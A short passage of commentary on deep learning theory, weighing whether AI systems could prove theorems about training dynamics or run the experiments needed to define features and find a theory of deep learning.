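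LawrenceC finds this the weakest of their replies, mostly because of doubts about how useful the theory is now. The second answer also has a problem. OpenAI's computer-checked proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory relied on earlier human work, but it shows that AI can settle deep mathematical questions, and a theorem about training dynamics needn't be any harder.

Much of deep learning theory, however, isn't ready for a proof. Mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted to prove about Yang–Mills theory, whereas Simon and colleagues are still asking which kind of simplicity training favours and how to define a feature. Answering these questions takes experiments and judgement about which quantities matter.

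AI systems may be well placed to do those experiments too. Unlike experiments on living cells, deep learning experiments run entirely on computers, so an AI agent can edit the code, start the runs and record any number from them. The explicit rules and easy measurements that encourage Simon and colleagues would help an AI researcher at least as much as a human one.

If AI finds a theory of deep learning before people do, it will have shown that a theory was possible. But it might not be the theory that Simon and colleagues want, because they ask for one that is simple and intuitive to people.
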